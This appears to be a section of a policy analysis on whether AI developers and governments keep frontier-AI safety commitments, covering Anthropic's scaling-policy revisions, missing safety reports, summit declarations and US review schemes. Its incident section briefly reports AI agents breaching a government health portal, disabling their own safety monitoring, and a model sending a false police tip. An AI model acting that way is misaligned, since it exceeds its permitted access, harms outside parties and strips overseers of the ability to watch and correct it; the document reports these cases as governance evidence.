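Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

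Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said this was to avoid a race to the bottom. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one narrow exception in this first version. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

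Anthropic broadened the exception in the policy's second version, in October 2024. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May 2025, still contained the promise that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the model's weights. But another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the American government for regulation. OpenAI's clause, which came six months after this exception first appeared, rests on much the same argument.

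Anthropic changed other parts of its policy as they were about to take effect. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. In May, the month it first put ASL-3 into force, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. These are employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users getting past its safeguards.

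Still, Anthropic applied the safeguards even though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It had estimated in the policy that meeting the security standard would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost as reasonable and said the policy had led it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. This is probably the best example of a company keeping a costly threshold promise.

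The next threshold concerned AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, replaced this threshold with a higher one and withdrew the general promise to pause.

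### What is left of the promise

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. But the stricter safeguards it had promised for more dangerous models are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone, since the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of model security as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies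 would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" as well, in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared that careless developers would overtake a careful one that paused, though it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay in limited circumstances. The latest version (3.4) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists them in an appendix table. The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automated research.

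| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
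| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or ones that Anthropic can't assess | No specific promise to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from the other three. It is also the prisoner's dilemma from the race models, where a developer loses most by being careful alone. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover. Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise to consider something, though the promise may be sincere.

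In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models it uses only internally as well as those it sells. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report needs independent review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, though since April 2026 the trust can demand a review in other cases.

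Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now put no value on any AI company's safety commitments. Williams and Freund were less alarmed. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They worry more that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without copying its Risk Reports.

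### Google's missing safety report

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a promise that was much easier to keep, which was to tell the public about a model's safety. According to Fortune (2025), Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. In Seoul it promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models' risks. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use and advertised it as leading common benchmarks, but it published nothing about safety tests.

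PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline from a campaign group, records what happened next. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the model an "experimental" release. On 9 April Google didn't answer direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it. On 16 April Google released a short safety report and a "preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers but didn't name them.

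That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, are rigorously checked by the institute and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

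The case against Google under the Seoul text is weaker than the letter suggests. The text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, and it calls for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before release. It calls the silence about government testing an explicit violation, and that charge is stronger because Google took five months to confirm that the institute was involved. The case under the White House promise is stronger still, because Google could defend itself only by arguing that a model anyone could use for free was not yet a major public release, which is hard to accept.

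The signatories seem to have understood this weakness. They asked Google to make its vague promises specific by defining deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, setting a timetable for its safety reports, and naming its testers and the dates of their tests.

Other companies have also used definitions to avoid reporting. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar dispute over a later update to Google's Deep Think model. Google first pointed to tests of the earlier version, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which suggests that Deep Think users had been using a new, unannounced model for seven days.

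### xAI's two deadlines

In February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due, xAI published only a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that xAI missed that deadline (Çelebi, 2025). Nolan (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July without any safety reports, and contrasted this with Musk's own warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The final framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline, and describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025).

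Writing a framework is a much smaller burden than pausing a model, so this case is better evidence about priorities than about competition. It also allows a rare comparison with a legal deadline. On 30 December 2025, shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, xAI (2025) updated its framework and added a statement that it complied with that law. The comparison isn't quite fair, because revising a document is easier than writing the first version, and xAI judged its own compliance. Still, the company had its update ready before the law took effect, after missing its own deadline by more than three months.

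### Telling people about incidents

In 2026 the two companies with the most detailed safety frameworks had to decide how quickly to admit that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had caused damage or trouble outside the company. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

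OpenAI has since become more open. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to have volunteered this. But OpenAI disclosed most of the 19 cases months after they happened, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were in total.

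Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must make some of them less realistic.

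In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's staff or software marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The Australian dates and the Philadelphia delay combine the time each company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to tell anyone. Separate figures would help, because slow discovery suggests weak monitoring, while slow reporting after a quick discovery suggests reluctance. Either way, both companies could be slow without clearly breaking their promises. The Seoul text set no deadline. Its signatories promised to share detailed information with governments "as appropriate", and they promised nothing to the owners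 of websites that their agents might disturb. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, so a false police tip falls well outside it.

### Restraint that cost something

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, never signed the Seoul commitments. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Honest customers also value a model that can find security flaws, so Moonshot gave up something it could have sold.

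But the sacrifice was fairly small. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent. The decision didn't ruin Moonshot's competitive position either. On 3 December the model led those with downloadable weights on an index that Raschka cites in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, and it can't recall them if the remaining skill proves too dangerous. One advantage of reducing risk by leaving material out of training is that the company doesn't need to keep a promise about that material afterwards.

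The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that the companies' models had helped them find weaknesses in cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Joint restraint is easier to keep up than the lone pause that Anthropic abandoned, because neither company can gain an advantage by publishing first if both hold back.

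This was arguably not purely voluntary. Days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies restricted their findings but announced no pause. There is also a respectable argument against pausing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but shouldn't slow down, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. It is too early to know whether the arrangement would survive a third developer publishing the same weaknesses.

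### What a few cases can support

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often companies break or weaken their promises. Journalists and campaigners notice a missing report or a deleted sentence, but they seldom hear when a company quietly skips tests or spends an extra month on them. The pressure also varied widely. Anthropic faced a possible halt to its business, while xAI only had to finish a document.

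The cases can still count against general claims. Anthropic's experience is strong evidence against the claim that a public promise and a concern for reputation are enough to keep a frontier developer to its commitments, because few companies had staked more of their reputation on such a promise. Its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards under uncertainty is equally good evidence against the claim that these promises never change what companies do. On the whole, companies kept the promises that one firm could manage alone and loosened those whose burden depended on what rivals did. This pattern matches the race models, though with so few cases the match could be partly luck.

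### Learning or retreat

The companies defend themselves by arguing that a framework should change as they learn. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, gives his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was making commitments it couldn't later abandon. He somewhat overstates the earlier warning, because the 2023 text provided for revisions but its exception for rivals covered only an extreme emergency.

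The argument for learning is strong in places. Anthropic found that its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. It looked for more evidence, including from an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better for a company to drop a promise openly than to leave it in place and not follow it.

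Some of the revisions do seem to be based on experience. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finding that the shorter one led to rushed work. It admitted that its latest round had finished three days late. It also added new thresholds in 2024 and 2025, which a company that only wanted to escape its promises wouldn't have done. But every change to the rules on when it would have to stop loosened them. Anthropic began with an exception for emergencies, widened it to cover careless rivals, and then gave up the general promise.

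What the company learned also matters. Better evidence that a model is less dangerous than feared is a good reason to relax a safeguard, but learning that rivals won't pause or that Congress won't legislate gives Anthropic no information about how dangerous its model is. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No outside body has to agree that the reason is good, whereas countries in the Montreal Protocol need other members' agreement to change the schedule for a chemical.

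Anthropic similarly writes in the policy itself that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. National regulation is one form this could take. Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but think a company that believes this should campaign harder for strong rules than Anthropic has so far.

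## What governments promised one another about AI, and what followed

If enough governments agreed, they could put all competing AI companies under outside governance, which no single company can do. Governments have been making promises to one another about frontier AI since November 2023. Most of these promises are short and their results are public, so they are easier to check than a company's promises about what it does inside its own labs.

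### What the signatories took on

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China, and New Zealand joined the following October. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies that reflect them. They added that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government that passed no rules could still say it had kept its word. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

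That meeting, in Seoul, produced two main government texts. On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which had an annex on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. The declaration, annex and statement are all in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but signed nothing in Seoul. Chinese officials still attended and took part in the safety talks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

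The Bletchley and Seoul texts never use "shall", the word that usually marks a duty in treaties. Instead, the leaders "support" and "strive", and the ministers "plan" and "aim". But governments often do things they have no legal duty to do, and two of the Seoul pledges were specific enough to check.

### Thresholds for severe risk

The companies in Seoul promised to set their own risk thresholds, while the ministers promised to work on common ones. The ministers' promise was potentially the most useful one any government made there. With a shared threshold, the public could have held every signatory to the same standard, and no company could have changed that standard by publishing a new document.

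The ministers made a reasonable start by naming two abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give real help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The governments planned to work on thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. This wording did not commit them to setting any. The British government described the agreement in stronger terms. It announced in a press release that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

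The summit in Paris in February 2025 produced no thresholds. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes a Paris statement concerned mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi a year later, has no thresholds either. No government seems to have announced that work on them had stopped. By contrast, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, outsiders could at least compare the old policy with the new one and read the company's reasons.

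Another promise in the same Ministerial Statement had a better result. The ministers resolved to support further scientific reports on AI risk and looked forward to the final version of the first one before the French summit, and it came out on time. That report already had a chair and a team of writers, whereas the ministers gave nobody the job of drafting thresholds. The report was also much less awkward for governments because it summarises evidence, while a threshold could one day require a government to tell one of its own leading companies to stop.

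Governments can fairly reply that the science wasn't ready. The ministers wrote that they needed more empirical data, and Anthropic's later tests were often inconclusive. Agreeing on a bad threshold might have been as misleading as Basel's risk weights. This is a good reason for missing the deadline but a weaker one for publishing nothing, since ministers could have issued provisional thresholds or a list of the points on which they disagreed.

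### A network of institutes, under new names

The other pledge was in the annex to the Seoul Declaration. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the annex, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it, have no seats of their own.

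Governments kept this promise quickly. It was an easier one to keep because several of them already had institutes whose staff wanted to compare methods, and joining the network didn't require anyone to restrict a company.

The institutes and their network then changed names. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the American government turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and kept all ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on the science of testing and announces that Britain will coordinate the group.

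Singh and colleagues describe how the institutes changed their mandates as well as their names. The institutes now concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and pay less attention to bias and freedom of speech. This may be an improvement for anyone mainly worried about catastrophe, since biological weapons were on the ministers' list in Seoul. The other item on that list, a model that evades human oversight, is less clearly a national security risk, so an institute with a security mandate could more easily neglect it.

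The network has met again in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This is useful because testers in London and Singapore who get different results from the same model need to know whether they ran different tests or the model behaved differently. But the network can't demand a model from a developer or inspect the developer's records. Each institute depends on the access it has in its own country, and Singh and colleagues report that the institutes now seek voluntary commitments from companies. Outside checking, the third requirement, needs competent inspectors who have a right of access, and the network helps only with their competence.

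### Leaving in Paris, returning in New Delhi

Nearly sixty countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't do enough about national security. The United States mostly wanted less regulation. Vice-President JD Vance said in his speech that the discussion should turn to AI's opportunities, and he criticised Europe's regulation as excessive.

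Britain and the United States broke no promise by declining to sign the Paris statement, because nothing they had signed at Bletchley or Seoul obliged them to sign again. They also lost very little. Both kept their places in the network of AI safety institutes, and ten months later Britain became its coordinator. A government can leave the AI summits' shared position by not signing the next statement, whereas a country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could lose trade, and one that left the Kyoto Protocol had to give formal notice.

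If a large country can refuse to sign without consequence, the host has to choose between a demanding text without that country's signature and an undemanding one with it. In New Delhi, in February 2026, the Indian hosts got both signatures back. Ninety countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk".

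Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing very different national approaches, and they read the result as a sign that governments could agree on the importance of public trust. Another explanation is that the declaration committed governments to so little that none had a reason to refuse. During the same week in New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," TIME reported. His statement didn't contradict the declaration his government had endorsed, because the declaration imposes no rules on anyone.

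One advantage of letting governments leave freely is that they can return without embarrassment or penalty. If refusing to sign in Paris had carried a penalty, the United States might not have signed in Seoul either.

### What New Delhi produced

In most of the declaration, the participants "take note" of voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from other countries, and principles for retraining workers. The closest thing to safety work is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are crude, and India had good reasons to care more about access to AI than about the most advanced models. Still, the declaration contains nothing that could replace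 the missing thresholds.

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve their testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The second promise may help with safety, since a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language its developers hardly tested. But neither promise concerns severe risk or specifies when a company should hold back a model. TIME observed that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

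### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations includes more countries than any AI summit. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments will discuss policy. The panel has 40 members who serve for three years. It will report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel reviews existing research, so it can tell governments what scientists know about a danger but can't inspect companies or set limits.

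The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The British delegate supported the panel but urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine also supported the panel but abstained because it suspected Russia's nominee of a conflict of interest.

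A week after the vote, the United States and Paraguay both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. The United States seems to have objected to the UN having any role in a technology that the delegate said would determine economic and strategic competition. It can't have been objecting to legal duties as such, because the panel, like the declaration, can't bind anyone. This counts against the common argument that all governments will join if a text is voluntary. Governments may refuse to take part even in a joint assessment of the evidence if they dislike the organisation behind it.

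### A treaty that binds and asks for little

One international agreement on AI does contain legal duties. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Almost every article uses the word "shall", and each country that ratifies the convention must turn its duties into national measures.

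Several of these duties are substantive. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. This could matter a good deal to someone wrongly refused a benefit by a government algorithm. Each party must also have an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must consider whether to ban uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with human rights.

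For frontier developers the convention is much looser:

| Subject | Duty of each party | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Address the risks from their AI systems | Apply the convention's principles to them, or take "other appropriate measures" |
| Testing before first use | Require it | Only "where appropriate" |
| Systems not yet available for use | None in most cases | Covered only if testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
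| National security | None under the convention | The party must still respect other international law |
| National defence | None | Wholly outside the convention |
| Reporting | Report within two years, then periodically | The party describes its own conduct |
| Disputes | Seek a peaceful settlement | No court can rule unless both sides choose one |

If one party never requires a test of a powerful new model and another party complains, the first can reply that a test wasn't appropriate for that kind of system. It can add that its consumer law already deals with the problem, since the convention lets parties "maintain" old measures as well as adopt new ones. The two governments then negotiate, and no judge decides who is right. In Abbott and Snidal's terms for international agreements, the convention ranks high on legal obligation but low on precision and on handing decisions to a third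 party. A government can accept a duty like this without expecting to change much.

The exemption for systems not yet in use leaves an especially large gap for frontier AI, because a model can be dangerous before its release. The Seoul commitments include risks during training, "as appropriate", so on this point the voluntary text covers more than the treaty.

The convention can't fairly be blamed for failing to do what its drafters didn't design it to do. They also expected to build on it, since the preamble says that further instruments may supplement it. But an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a single government can block a stricter rule. A party can also leave with a little over three months' notice.

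The convention isn't in force yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, more than two years after the convention opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU, which isn't a member of the Council, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. That ratification may change little for companies, since the EU declared that it would meet its obligations concerning them through its existing AI Act. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose the looser option of taking other measures.

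### Wide agreement and uneven rules

Defenders of non-binding texts can point to who signed them:

| Text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
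| Paris statement, 2025 | Nearly 60 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU, with one ratification | Signed only | Signed only | No |

China could not have signed the convention, because only members of the Council, the EU and countries that helped negotiate the text may sign. Other countries can join only once it is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite them. A voluntary declaration has no such barrier, and in the Bletchley declaration the Chinese government publicly accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. This was valuable because a treaty on the most dangerous models would be of little use without China, and governments that have never discussed the risk are unlikely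 to negotiate one.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a broader case for many overlapping arrangements instead of one central authority. They argue that AI changes too fast and raises too many kinds of problem for any single body, and that when one effort in a loose network fails, others can carry on. They compare this with the internet, which also has no central governing body, though they admit that its engineers had to add security and privacy later. The lapsed threshold pledge counts against their model. After it failed in Paris, the governments in New Delhi didn't take it up, and the UN panel has no power to set limits. Kerry and colleagues also concede that wider groups of countries have less common ground, which is consistent with the table.

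There is some evidence that non-binding texts can spread. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) covers 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. The documents share priorities, such as accountability for algorithms and data protection, but differ in how to achieve them. Turbov had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. He thinks this kind of agreement lasts longer than a negotiated bargain because it comes from shared problems and doesn't depend on governments staying friendly. His best example is the OECD's AI principles, which were non-binding in 2019. By 2024 the G20 had endorsed them and national strategies referred to them. But his evidence comes from what organisations write, and those that agree AI should be accountable may still disagree about when a developer must stop.

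The main worry on the other side is that developers will go wherever the rules are weakest. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. The article gives no example of an AI company that has moved for this reason. Moving a frontier laboratory would also be expensive, because the new site would need scarce staff, huge data centres and a reliable supply of chips.

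A developer can benefit from weak rules without moving, because it may already be in a country that has few of them, and none of the summit texts commits that country to a minimum standard. Turbov would judge differing national rules by whether they give equivalent protection, which is sensible, but someone has to decide whether they do. He describes how Asia-Pacific governments rely on officials to approve important uses of AI, while South-East Asian ones require that people know when AI affects a decision about them. Either approach might protect someone applying for a loan but would do little about a model that becomes dangerous during training.

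The United Nations University proposes that countries recognise one another's safety certificates, and that developers keep records of how they trained and tested their models as a condition of selling them. The scheme wouldn't need a world regulator, and it would give companies a reason to comply wherever they were based. But a country can shut a developer out of its market only if its law allows it, so even this fairly modest cooperation depends on binding rules at home.

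## The American voluntary system of 2026

Most of the leading developers are American, including 11 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and no federal law requires them to test their models for severe risks. When a hospital in Seoul or a bank in London uses an American model, it relies on whatever checks the developer went through at home. Ziosi (2026) similarly argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its frontier AI law will affect governance around the world.

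In 2026 the Trump administration built a voluntary system with two parts. In one, the government examines powerful models before release. The other, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerns how companies control and audit their own models.

### Thirty days with the government

President Trump created the review in an executive order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom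 the developer and the government choose together.

The early access is meant to help defenders. For example, if a new model can find flaws in the software that small American banks use, the banks' suppliers can use a few weeks of early access to repair those flaws before criminals get the model. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for such flaws and the distribution of patches. None of this requires the power to block releases, so a voluntary scheme suits it fairly well.

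The scheme is less suited to a model that nobody should release. The order has no provision for what happens if officials conclude that a model shouldn't be released, and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit. The developer could therefore release the model anyway. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so the order's definition would exclude a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

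Other countries have less information. The order doesn't specify whether trusted partners can be foreign, and allied governments can't know where the threshold is unless the US government tells them. A British bank that isn't a partner would get the model at the same time as criminals trying to steal from it.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days may be enough to run a hacking benchmark, but is probably too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic used to study biological risk.

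Law firms took the order seriously even though it was voluntary. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Ropes & Gray called it voluntary in form but stressed the institutions it builds, including the NSA's benchmarks. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and thought the framework could lead to more substantial federal oversight. TechTarget warned that companies with government contracts might be unofficially required to take part.

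### An unpublished rulebook

On 4 August, about when the 60 days ran out, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters and is less certain than the text of the order.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it. During the review, the model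 stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it.

The limit on employees is unusual because many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked how companies use their own unreleased models. But the limit lasts at most 30 days, and a developer may already have been using a model internally for months by the time it is nearly ready for launch.

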